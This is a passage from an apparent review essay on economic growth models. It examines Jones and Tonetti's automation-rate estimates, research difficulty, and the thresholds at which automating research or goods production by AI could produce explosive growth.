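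The results also changed considerably within a few months. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points or more and found that the freeze removed essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February webinar, attributes around half of past growth to automation, though it may define the question differently. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post about a later draft, σ was 0.2 and the automation rate was about 2 percent. Those two changes nearly cancel, since automation adds 2.5 percent a year to effective labor with the July values and 2.4 percent with the March ones.

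Other measures of automation give mixed support. *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a study of American jobs by Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson. The main change they detected over two decades was that jobs gradually became more suitable for automation because machines had taken over neighboring tasks, which fits a steady rate of automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, found a less steady pace of automation. They used industry data to infer how fast machines displaced workers from existing tasks and how fast new tasks brought workers back. Over the preceding three decades, displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks had appeared. In Jones and Tonetti's series, by contrast, automation slowed slightly after 2000. Faster automation would help explain why capital's share of income rose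 in that period, but so would the slower improvement of machines described in the previous section.

The size of the machines' lead is also disputed. Jones and Tonetti report that Benjamin Jones and Liu inferred the productivity of machines in manufacturing from industry data and found that it had grown little since 1960. Their method assumed that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth, so it is not a clean test either. But their result is very different from a lead of 3 points or more in every sector.

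On balance, there is good evidence that machines took over a large share of people's tasks after 1950, since few would dispute that they took over much of farming, telephone switching and payroll. But the claim that automation accounts for most of TFP growth depends on the rate of automation having been close to 1.7 percent, and the evidence for that rate is weak.

### What past automation implies for ideas

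The automation series covers all of private business. If laboratories automated their tasks at the same pace, automation added about 2.4 percent a year (1.7/0.7) to effective research input. This figure is a rough guide to how much help from machines would raise the estimate of research difficulty, an effect noted in the first section.

Suppose the number of researchers grew by 4 percent a year and ideas, as measured by TFP, grew by 1.3 percent. Without automation, the research difficulty is 4/1.3, or about 3.1, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. With automation, it is 6.4/1.3, or about 4.9.

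The table shows several such combinations, all of which produce idea growth of 1.3 percent. The last two columns show what the long-run growth rate would have been under each combination if one of the two sources had stopped.

| Automation's addition to research input | Research difficulty | Idea growth with researchers alone | Idea growth with automation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.1 | 1.3% | 0% |
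| 1 point | 3.8 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2.4 points | 4.9 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Economists call this an identification problem, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns, in this case how much automation contributed and how quickly ideas got harder to find. Steady growth is therefore consistent with either a large or a small contribution from automation, but a larger contribution would mean that ideas got harder to find more quickly.

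A longer record of the same kind would not help, because when both inputs grow steadily, every year shows the same result. Looking at single products, as Bloom and colleagues did, would help only if somebody also measured how research on those products had been automated. For computer chips, for example, better design software may have hidden part of the rise in research difficulty.

The calculation depends on three assumptions that may be wrong: that research was automated at the same rate as the rest of the economy, that σ is also 0.3 for research tasks, and that laboratories had enough machines throughout for researchers to be the bottleneck. Research could have been automated faster or slower than the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use a difficulty of 3 in the forecasting half of their paper, but that value is not strictly comparable with 4.9 because ideas in their model improve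 people and machines at individual tasks instead of raising TFP directly.

### Evidence that could separate the two histories

One test that requires no data on machines is to measure what happens after a field suddenly gains researchers. The faster ideas get harder to find, the smaller the benefit of extra researchers and the sooner it fades. If a field's research workforce jumps by 10 percent and then grows as before, its stock of ideas eventually ends up about 3.1 percent higher than it otherwise would have been with a difficulty of 3.1, but only 2.0 percent higher with a difficulty of 4.9. Half of the temporary boost to growth is gone after about 17 years in the first case and 11 in the second. A sudden change in funding or immigration could provide such a jump, as long as it was unrelated to new tools or to how promising the field looked.

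The slowdown in American research employment is the reverse of such a jump, but it is a poor test. If growth in the number of researchers fell permanently from 4 to 2 percent, idea growth would eventually drop to about 0.65 percent without automation and 0.9 percent with it. This gap of a quarter of a percentage point would take decades to develop fully, and ordinary swings in TFP growth are larger.

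A second approach is to measure automation in laboratories directly. The calculation depends on how much labor each switch frees, so the most useful record would show how scientists in a field divided their hours among tasks before and after a new instrument arrived. Laboratory notebooks, grant budgets and old job advertisements might contain some of this information. Comparing laboratories that got an automatic DNA sequencer early with similar ones that got it late would show how much the freed hours added to discovery. The comparison would also have to account for freed hours spent on new tasks, such as analyzing the extra data.

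Changes within one field are safer evidence than comparisons between fields. If machines spread fastest in fields where discoveries are plentiful for other reasons, comparing fields will overstate the effect of automation.

Economists have begun to build longer records for the economy as a whole. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, built a measure of the tasks that American workers perform and used it to test a model of automation against labor's share of income in each industry. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used language models to estimate how exposed workers were to new technology over almost two centuries, and combined the estimates with census data on occupations. Either record could be used to check Jones and Tonetti's dates. But exposure covers more than automation, because a new technology can also make a worker's remaining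 tasks more valuable. Records of occupations also miss changes within a job.

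## Will the automation rate stay constant?

The simple model assumes a value for the automation rate, x. In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti instead derive x from firms' decisions. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Under some conditions, x then settles at a constant value on its own. With their estimates for the United States, however, that value is far above the historical rate, and both automation and growth speed up for at least the next 50 years.

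### Why firms automate more tasks

The model arranges tasks along a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest for machines to the hardest. In slightly simplified form, its main equations are

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ

productivity of machines at task i = Q^θk · (1 − i)^μ

productivity of people at every task = Q^θℓ

Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. R is research spending, a fixed share of output, so machines that help produce goods also help produce ideas. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling research spending doubles the ideas found in a year, and φ has the same meaning as before. When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, machines improve by θk percent and people by θℓ percent. Jones and Tonetti set θk at 4.13 and θℓ at 0.5. The exponent μ measures how quickly tasks get harder for machines along the line.

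Two changes make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. Machines can improve faster than people, or wages can rise relative to the cost of renting a machine. If the income shares of capital and labor are constant, wages rise relative to machine rents as fast as capital per worker grows, so

x = [(θk − θℓ) × growth of ideas + growth of capital per worker] / μ

If μ is 4, machines have to become 4 percent cheaper relative to workers for firms to automate 1 percent of the remaining human tasks. The term (1 − i)^μ makes this true whether people still do half of all tasks or a hundredth. The automation rate is therefore constant whenever ideas and capital per worker grow at constant rates.

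The result depends on how steeply tasks get harder for machines. Jones and Tonetti fitted this difficulty curve to capital's share of income and the share of tasks automated in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. But data on the first 81 percent of tasks are weak evidence about how hard the last few percent will be.

### The feedback strength, Φ

Ideas improve machines, better machines lead to more automation and more output, and output pays for more research. On a balanced growth path, income per person grows at

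g = Φ(g + n)

where n is population growth, g + n is the growth of total output, and

Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] × [θℓ + θk·κ/(1 − κ)]

The first bracket converts growth of research spending into growth of ideas. When λ is 1, it equals one divided by the research difficulty. The second bracket converts growth of ideas into growth of income, and accounts for the extra machines that a richer economy builds. In that bracket, κ is capital's long-run share of income, 1/[μ(1 − σ)].

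Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year. Output then also grows by 1 percent, which pays for ideas that raise growth by another Φ percent. The additional output pays for further ideas, which add Φ² percent, and so on. If Φ is below 1, these additions shrink and the total is finite:

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 percent, income per person grows by 2 percent a year if Φ is 2/3 and by 19 percent if it is 0.95. If Φ is 1 or more and the population is growing, no constant growth rate is possible and growth keeps accelerating.

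For private business, Jones and Tonetti use a λ of 1 and a research difficulty of 3. Capital's long-run share comes to 36 percent and Φ to 0.95. (They list μ as 3.46 and a parameter left out of the equations above as 3.93, but their results require a μ of 3.93, so they appear to have swapped the two.)

In this version of the economy, the automation rate does become constant, but at about 11 percent a year, more than six times the historical average. At that rate, machines would take over half of people's remaining tasks about every six years. Growth is also very close to exploding, because Φ would exceed 1 if capital's long-run share were 38 percent instead of 36, with everything else unchanged. Capital's actual share was above 38 percent in 2023, though its average since 1950 is below that.

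### How much depends on the measured automation rate

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that links Φ to the historical data:

Φ ≈ [improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, σ is 0.3 and total output grows by 3 percent a year, the formula becomes (0.5% + 1.43x)/3%, where x is the historical automation rate. The table shows the result for several possible values of x. These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

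| Historical automation rate | Φ | Long-run growth per person | Long-run automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the estimate) | 0.57 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1.05% | 0.67 | 2% | 1.05% |
| 1.4% | 0.83 | 5% | 2.8% |
| 1.6% | 0.93 | 13% | 7.5% |
| 1.7% (the estimate) | 0.98 | 41% | 24% |
| 1.75% | 1.00 | Explosive | Keeps rising |

The approximation gives a Φ of 0.98 at the estimated automation rate, compared with 0.95 from the exact formula. This small difference changes long-run growth from 19 to 41 percent, so neither number is a useful prediction. Raising the historical automation rate from 1.05 to 1.75 percent changes the long-run outcome from steady 2 percent growth to explosive growth. The data do not show which rate is correct, because nobody has checked the underlying classification of tasks closely enough.

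In the second row, the historical and long-run automation rates are equal. Firms' own decisions would keep an economy with this rate on its current path, with constant automation and 2 percent growth, so the simple model's assumption would be correct. In the row with half the estimated rate, automation and growth would both slow, but that row leaves out gains from other sources, such as better products. If automation had been that slow, such gains would make up about 0.6 percentage points of annual growth in the historical accounts. If they continued, long-run growth would be higher than the row shows.

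Past growth was steady, but the central estimate predicts faster growth because Jones and Tonetti assume that the drag in the historical accounts will gradually disappear. This drag consists of unexplained influences that lowered productivity by 0.6 percent a year.

Without a drag, the same accounts would imply an automation rate of 1.26 percent, a Φ of 0.77 and long-run growth of 3.3 percent. With the automation rate of 1.05 percent implied by Jones's earlier growth accounting, growth would remain at 2 percent. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on whether a drag that nobody has identified really slowed productivity.

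### Simulations based on past automation

Jones and Tonetti simulate the economy from 2020 under three alternative assumptions about the hardest tasks. In the first, machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that, at least for several decades, these might include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. In the second, the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the third, machines eventually become cheaper than people at everything.

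| Hardest tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth if past patterns continue | Growth if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% never automated | Falls to zero | Rises for decades, then falls to a low rate | Rises quickly, then falls to a low rate |
| Human share shrinks toward zero | Stays at about 36% | Rises slowly toward 19% | Explodes |
| All automated | Rises to 100% | Explodes | Explodes |

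In the first case, growth eventally falls to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep, currently 0.5 percent a year by assumption. Output also has a ceiling at any given time. With σ at 0.3, even if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95 percent of costs, output would rise to only about 3.6 times its previous level.

If past patterns continue, however, the three paths are nearly identical for about 75 years. Growth rises because firms automate faster, and automation is still far from reaching the few tasks that machines may never do. Economic data from the coming decades will therefore provide little evidence about which of the three cases is correct.

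The speed-up is also small. By 2060, income per person is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In their introduction, Jones and Tonetti write that growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. But to gain 13 percent by 2060, growth must average 2.3 percent over 40 years, so it probably passes 2.5 percent by around 2060.

Some of this increase is not due to automation. If a drag of 0.6 points a year disappears, growth rises by at least that much, which is more than the entire increase from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. The drag disappears slowly in the simulation, so its decline explains only part of the change by 2060. Still, the near-term forecast is weaker evidence of a feedback between ideas and automation than it first appears.

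The results changed considerably in the first months of 2026.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not given |
| Φ, past patterns | 1.40 | 0.95 | Not given |
| Growth in 2020 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Extra income by 2060, past patterns | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, computer-like progress | Not simulated | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In January, Jones and Tonetti found that growth would explode even if people always kept some tasks, as long as the share they kept shrank toward zero. By March, they were assuming a lower σ and slower improvement in machines, and growth in that case approached a constant rate instead. The forecast for 2060 changed much less than the long-run outcome, because even explosive growth starts slowly. The May figures come from Jones's lecture slides.

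### Simulations based on the computer industry

The second set of simulations assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere," after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This assumption raises θk from 4.13 to 9.96 and Φ to 2.06.

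Growth is then 4.2 percent a year at the start, 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income per person in 2040 is 2.4 times what it would have been with 2 percent growth. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being a useful description at some earlier point, when the economy runs short of something the model leaves out, such as energy or land.

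Even the recent upswing in American productivity fell well short of 4.2 percent a year, so the economy did not start on this path in 2020, but it could still start later.

Computers are also unusual because engineers could raise their performance for decades by making transistors smaller. Cranes and hospital beds cannot be improved that way. AI may help engineers improve other machines faster, but the computer industry's record is not evidence that those machines can improve as quickly as computers did.

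### Why growth accelerates slowly

Weak links delay the benefits of even extremely good machines. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of income, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

For small shares, the gain is approximately s × σ/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5, the gain about equals the share, which is why the first section put the gain from unlimited free software at only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labor income, or a third of GDP.

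| Work automated with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Even these modest gains could raise growth noticeably if they came quickly. A gain of 50 percent over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, and a gain of 19 percent would add nearly 2.

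The second row probably understates the benefit, because the formula omits any further work by the people whose tasks are automated. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, each of those tasks would have twice as much labor. Output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19 percent with σ at 0.3, and by 100 percent instead of 50 percent with σ at 0.5. Retraining would take time, and some people would be less good at their new tasks, so the true gain would probably lie between the two figures for each value of σ.

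Another reason for the slow start is that the feedback takes effect through economic growth itself. Output has to rise before it can pay for more research. In a simple approximation with only one variable, income becomes infinite after

1 / [(Φ − 1) × initial growth rate]

years. With the January values, a Φ of 1.40 and initial growth of 1.4 percent, this takes 178 years. Each time income doubles, the growth rate rises by only about a third, and the first doubling takes 43 years.

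With computer-like progress, the growth rate roughly doubles whenever income doubles, and growth explodes after about 23 years in the approximation. It takes nearly 40 years in the full simulation, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the time needed to automate the remaining weak links.

In a 2026 article, Jones wrote that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated almost all weak links, but that this would probably take decades. His slides use self-driving cars as an example of such delays. Robotic cars completed a desert race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

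### A model in which automation slows down

Automation could also slow over time. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies an economy in which machines improve by learning from data. The data make machines better at the tasks they already do and allow them to take over new ones. If machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time.

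This is much slower than shrinking by a constant fraction each year. If the human share halves each time the number of years since the start doubles, for instance, the automation rate is 2 percent after 50 years, 1 percent after 100 and 0.5 percent after 200. A human share of 50 percent in year 50 would then fall to 12.5 percent by year 200, compared with about 2.5 percent if the automation rate had stayed at 2 percent.

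In the constant-rate model, growth slows if the automation rate x falls, but in the model of Farboodi and colleagues, growth can still explode once people save and invest in more machines, while wages stagnate in the long run. The results differ mainly because people do not remain the bottleneck in the second model. According to *Data-Driven Automation*, capital's share of income rises when σ is below 1, because the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs the falling prices of what they already produce.

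In both models, automation depends on incentives and technology, but the models predict opposite changes in its rate. The American data show a roughly steady rate and do not clearly support either model.

### Could AI change the parameters?

Coey (2026) criticizes the January version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that the model contains little specific to AI. The model treats research as one activity with fixed parameters, estimated from decades in which AI barely existed. But AI may help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ.

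Φ is so close to 1 that a small change of this kind would matter. If φ rose from −2 to −1.85, growth would eventually explode. But −2 could just as easily be too high, because if automation helped in the past, research difficulty would be higher. If research difficulty were 3.5 instead of 3, Φ would be 0.82 and long-run growth would be 4.5 percent.

Jones and Tonetti had already simulated a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity. After 20 years, income per person was 22 percent above trend, compared with 4 percent without the increase, and growth had been about one percentage point faster. In their framework, using AI in research can therefore have a substantial effect within two decades if it makes research that much more productive.

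Coey also objects that ideas in the model improve all machines at once, even though companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. But companies have always had these reasons. Car makers, for example, tried to automate the most expensive steps in their factories, and the historical automation rate already includes the results.

However, the incentive to automate should get stronger. If labor keeps about the same share of income while people's share of tasks falls from 19 to 5 percent, each remaining task will cost almost four times its current share of income, so companies would gain much more from automating it. The model includes how higher wages affect whether companies use existing machines, but not how they affect what researchers choose to invent.

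Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, these workers would be capital, since companies can buy as many as they want and the tasks they do count as automated. Adding a separate category for them would change little unless they could take over many more tasks than other machines could, which would raise x.

Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than building models with them. His remaining objections concern AI that helps improve AI, which the next section covers, and tasks that people and machines do together.

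### Reorganizing work around AI

In the model, either a person or a machine does each task. In practice, people often share a task with AI. A programmer might describe a function, let the AI write it and then correct the result. If AI makes people better at the tasks they keep, it directly strengthens the weak links. Raising θℓ from 0.5 to 1, with everything else unchanged, would increase Φ from 0.95 to 1.12.

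The historical accounts put baseline growth at about zero, so they provide little evidence that earlier tools had such an effect. But that estimate is uncertain, and AI can help with writing or diagnosis in ways that older machines could not.

Companies can also change the order and grouping of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step with or without help from AI, or AI can do several consecutive steps, called a chain. Sometimes it makes sense to give AI a step at which a person has the advantage, because handing work back and forth between people and AI adds to the company's costs.

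Productivity gains need not be proportional to improvements in AI. Suppose AI can do nine of the ten steps in a job, but a person has to check the first half, do the missing step in the middle and explain the rest to the AI. Once AI can do the missing step, a single check at the end may be enough, so a small technical improvement can save far more labor than that step required. If many companies reach this point at about the same time, x could rise suddenly after years in which AI seemed to save little work.

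The best reply is that companies also had to reorganize to use earlier technologies, and they did so slowly. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to transform the economy. He also notes that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

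This history is good evidence that decades can pass between when a technology can do a task and when that task is automated across the economy. It is weaker evidence about how fast the change happens once reorganization begins. AI may also shorten the delay because, unlike electric motors, it can help rewrite a company's software and procedures.

### How long will people be the weak links?

The dispute over σ is partly about whether estimates from the past apply to AI. With the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, the approximation gives a Φ of 0.80 if σ is 0.1 and 1.3 if σ is 0.5. If σ is high enough, the feedback has no limit. Jones and Tonetti put this threshold at 0.82 in January, and it is about 0.75 with the March parameters.

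More capable machines do not necessarily raise σ, because σ measures how easily one task can replace another, not how many tasks machines can do. A house needs both a design and a roof, even if software designs it very well. Over decades, though, companies can redesign products to need less of a scarce task, as furniture makers did when they left assembly to the customer. And in computer vision research, the estimated elasticity between computing and scientists is about 1, as an earlier section reported.

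A more radical objection is that σ will soon stop mattering. One blogger who attended a 2026 talk on the model argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another. The historical data end too early to reflect much of this change. He expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Human labor would then no longer be the weak link, although energy or other inputs might be.

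The argument is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which σ slows growth mainly because people keep doing some of the essential tasks. The two differ on timing. For the human share of tasks to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2040, the automation rate would have to average about 17 percent a year, ten times the historical rate. With σ at 0.3, effective labor would then grow by about 25 percent a year, so growth rates close to the blogger's would be possible if there were enough machines.

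But building the machines would require much more investment. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, the economy would need to invest about three quarters of its output to make capital grow by 25 percent a year, compared with a fifth in the model. Investment could be lower if robots quickly became cheaper or could build other robots, but factories, mines and power plants would also have to expand extraordinarily fast.

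In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively but expect a long delay before this affects GDP. They call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. That would still be at least twice the historical rate, and well above the growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulation for that period if past patterns continue. Even economists who reject the most dramatic forecasts may therefore expect automation to speed up considerably.

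## If partial automation can set off explosive growth, why has it not done so?

Some models predict explosive growth long before machines do every task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the threshold at automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector, or 20 percent of tasks in computer hardware research alone. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have taken over 13 percent of the tasks people still did about once every eight years, or nine times in all, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent. Either past automation differs from the kind these thresholds describe, or the models leave out something that has kept growth steady.

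### Complete automation of research

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Automating all goods production gives the milder kind of explosive growth, as long as technology keeps improving, because machines then make more machines without human labor. If a machine produces 40 percent of its own value each year and people invest a fifth of output, the capital stock grows by 8 percent a year before wear. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, this rate rises to 16 percent.

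Automating all research can give a singularity. With capital, K, in place of researchers, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = K·A^φ

Capital grows with output, and output grows with ideas. If capital kept exact pace with ideas, the growth rate of ideas would be proportional to A^φ. With φ above 0, each new idea would therefore raise the growth rate, and ideas that start out growing at a rate g₀ would become infinite after

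1 / (φ·g₀)

years. If φ is 0.5 and ideas start out growing at 2 percent, this takes 100 years. Growth reaches 4 percent after 50 years, 20 percent after 90 and 200 percent after 99. The first doubling of ideas takes 29 years, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

Capital falls behind ideas in this model, but not by enough to prevent the explosion. Having more capital relative to ideas makes ideas grow faster and capital grow more slowly. Multiplying the two growth rates cancels these effects, leaving a product proportional to A^φ. Ideas eventually grow faster than capital, so their growth rate must exceed the square root of this product, which is proportional to A^(φ/2). This exponent is half as large as before but still positive, which is enough for a singularity.

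If φ is negative, growth does not explode, even if machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond with fewer and fewer fish. A machine that can absorb far more of the literature than any scientist is better at finding ideas, but it does not add to the ideas left to find. With a research difficulty of 3, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Research could still speed up a great deal for a time while laboratories fill with machines.

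Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that even in theory a singularity is harder to reach than these equations suggest. In the equations, each idea speeds up research immediately, but engineers must design a better chip, manufacture it and start using it before it can help with the next design. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so output stays finite however much each round adds.

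A singularity requires the rounds to keep getting shorter. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Real rounds would reach a minimum length well before that point. Even without a singularity, growth could still accelerate dramatically for a long time.

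### When partial automation is enough

If σ equals 1, growth can explode while people still do much of the work. Write β_G for the share of goods tasks that machines do and β_R for their share of research tasks. Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Output eventually rises by 1/(1 − β_G) percent, as in Zeira's model. Laboratories get more machines in the same proportion, which raises research input by β_R/(1 − β_G) percent. To keep ideas growing at their old rate, research input has to rise by 1 − φ percent. Growth therefore accelerates if

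β_R / (1 − β_G) > 1 − φ

If φ is 0.5 and machines do half of the tasks in both sectors, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so growth explodes. One of the errors Trammell corrected was in the last step of the proof of this result.

Realistic values fall far short of this condition. If research difficulty is 3.1, as in Bloom and colleagues' data, and machines do 10 percent of research tasks and 40 percent of goods tasks, the left side is only 0.17, against 3.1 on the right. Multiplying both sides by 0.6, the share of goods tasks that people do, turns this into 0.1 against 1.86. The table shows the effect of more automation when the population grows by 1 percent a year.

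| Research tasks automated | Goods tasks automated | Rise in research input when ideas rise by 1% (3.1% needed) | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.17% | 0.57% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.83% | 0.74% |
| 100% | 40% | 1.67% | 1.16% |
| 100% | 60% | 2.50% | 4.17% |
| 100% | 68% | 3.13% | Explosive |

The first growth rate is well below 2 percent because it excludes temporary sources of growth, such as the rising share of workers in research. Completely automating research would double this rate, but growth would explode only if machines also took over about 46 percent of the goods tasks that people do now, bringing machines' share of all goods tasks to 68 percent.

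Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, get the same 68 percent by asking how much of production must come from inputs that people can expand by investing. They think an economy where AI can do most human work would easily meet this threshold. Land and other natural resources would still be in limited supply, but Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5 percent.

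In a model with one kind of research, growth has stayed steady because the economy has never been near the threshold for explosive growth. Steady growth is harder to explain when research on computers has its own, much lower difficulty.

### Feedback between kinds of research

Davidson and colleagues model research as a network of sectors. Better chips speed up research on software, better software speeds up research on chips, and both help in other fields. This is the technological feedback loop. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

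A stripped-down version with only the technological loop shows where the low thresholds come from. Suppose research machines are computers, and their output depends on the quality of both chips and software. If σ is 1, growth then accelerates when

(share of chip research automated / difficulty of chip research) + (share of software research automated / difficulty of software research) > 1

Jones estimates the difficulty of chip research at 0.2, so automating 20 percent of it is enough on its own to set off explosive growth. For software, Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson that implies a difficulty of a little less than 1. If it is exactly 1, machines need to do about 17 percent of the tasks in each field. Davidson and colleagues' threshold for all sectors is 13 percent, presumably lower because it includes the economic loop and research in other fields.

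Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which machines do all software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. They calibrate it to trends in AI progress, and it reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified version of their model, fully automating software research contributes 1 to the sum, which is exactly the threshold, and automating 5 percent of chip research adds 0.25, which is enough for acceleration.

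The thresholds depend on estimates of research difficulty, which may be wrong. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate for chips assumes that the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. If half of the progress in chips came from better optics and chemistry rather than the industry's own research, the difficulty would be about 0.4 and the threshold would rise to 40 percent. Software research may also need data from the real economy, which more computing power alone does not provide.

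### The missing explosion in chips

Chip research is the hardest case for this model to explain, because its threshold is very low and automation began early. It also has the model's feedback loop, since faster chips speed up the software that designers use to lay out circuits. Nobody has measured what share of the work machines took over, but it would be surprising if it had always stayed below 20 percent, because so much of chip design is calculation.

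Transistor density grew by a fairly steady 35 percent a year, while the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent a year. If the loop had passed its threshold, chips would have improved faster and faster even with a fixed number of researchers.

Long product cycles are a poor explanation for the lack of explosive growth. Ord's argument rules out infinite progress in a finite time if every round takes some minimum time, but growth can still accelerate from one round to the next. If a chip generation takes about two years, some 25 generations have passed in half a century, which is enough for an acceleration to become visible.

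### Counting automation from today

A defender of the thresholds can reply that they start from today's baseline, which already includes past automation, so 20 percent means a fifth of the tasks that chip researchers still do themselves. Another reply, which turns out to be the same argument, is that the estimate of research difficulty leaves out past automation, so the true difficulty is higher than 0.2.

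Suppose machines have long done a constant share b of chip research, and their output has grown as fast as transistor density. Total research input then grew by 7 percent times 1 − b, plus 35 percent times b. Dividing by the 35 percent growth in density gives the true research difficulty:

0.2 + 0.8b

If b, the share of tasks already automated, is 10 percent, the difficulty is 0.28. The explosion threshold is then 28 percent of all tasks, so machines would have to take over another 18 percent, which is one fifth of the 90 percent that people still do. If b is 50 percent, the threshold is 60 percent, and machines would have to take over another 10 percent, again one fifth of what people still do. The 20 percent threshold is therefore correct for any constant amount of past automation, as long as it counts only the tasks people still do.

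But the argument works only if the automated share was constant. With a difficulty of 0.28, raising the share from 10 to 20 percent would have doubled the long-run growth of transistor density, from 35 to 70 percent a year. At a share of 28 percent, growth would have exploded. If machines gradually took over more of chip research, as they seem to have done, the model can produce steady progress only if ideas also became harder to find at just the right pace to offset the automation, and nothing in the model would make that happen.

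Economists could also measure automation by spending. When σ is 1, machines' share of the budget equals their share of the tasks, so a laboratory that still spends 10 percent of its budget on machines has, in the model's terms, automated nothing new. Much of the history of automated research would not count as automation by this measure. Layout software, for example, cut months of work to hours, but it would count only to the extent that it raised the share of spending on machines.

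Under this definition, the historical record no longer contradicts the model, but the conditions for its forecast are harder to meet. Automating the next 13 percent of tasks would have to raise machines' share of research budgets by a comparable amount, which economists could observe in company accounts. Trammell and Korinek report that capital's share of spending in AI research is already substantial and is rising at an accelerating rate.

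### Are AI systems a different kind of machine?

Earlier research machines each did one thing and left people with new tasks, such as programming and interpreting data. A general AI system could take over many of the new tasks too, so automation would no longer create work that only people can do. Trammell and Korinek argue that inventing new tasks cannot protect human work forever, because people have a finite set of abilities. Once machines have all these abilities, they can do any new task that people can.

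AI researchers would also have advantages over additional human researchers. A laboratory can run many copies of its best system, whereas a growing profession has to hire less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that without this decline in average ability, the research difficulty would be about 1.7 instead of 3. A laboratory can also build a larger system instead of adding separate ones, and a larger system may find combinations of ideas that no single brain could consider.

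The price of machine workers may be another reason why there was no early sign of an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output growing by 30 percent a year. They calculate that if people invest a fifth of output, growth can reach that rate without any improvement in technology once a machine worker costs about $15,000. They estimate that the computing cost of matching a human brain is roughly the same, assuming that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that equally efficient software exists. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

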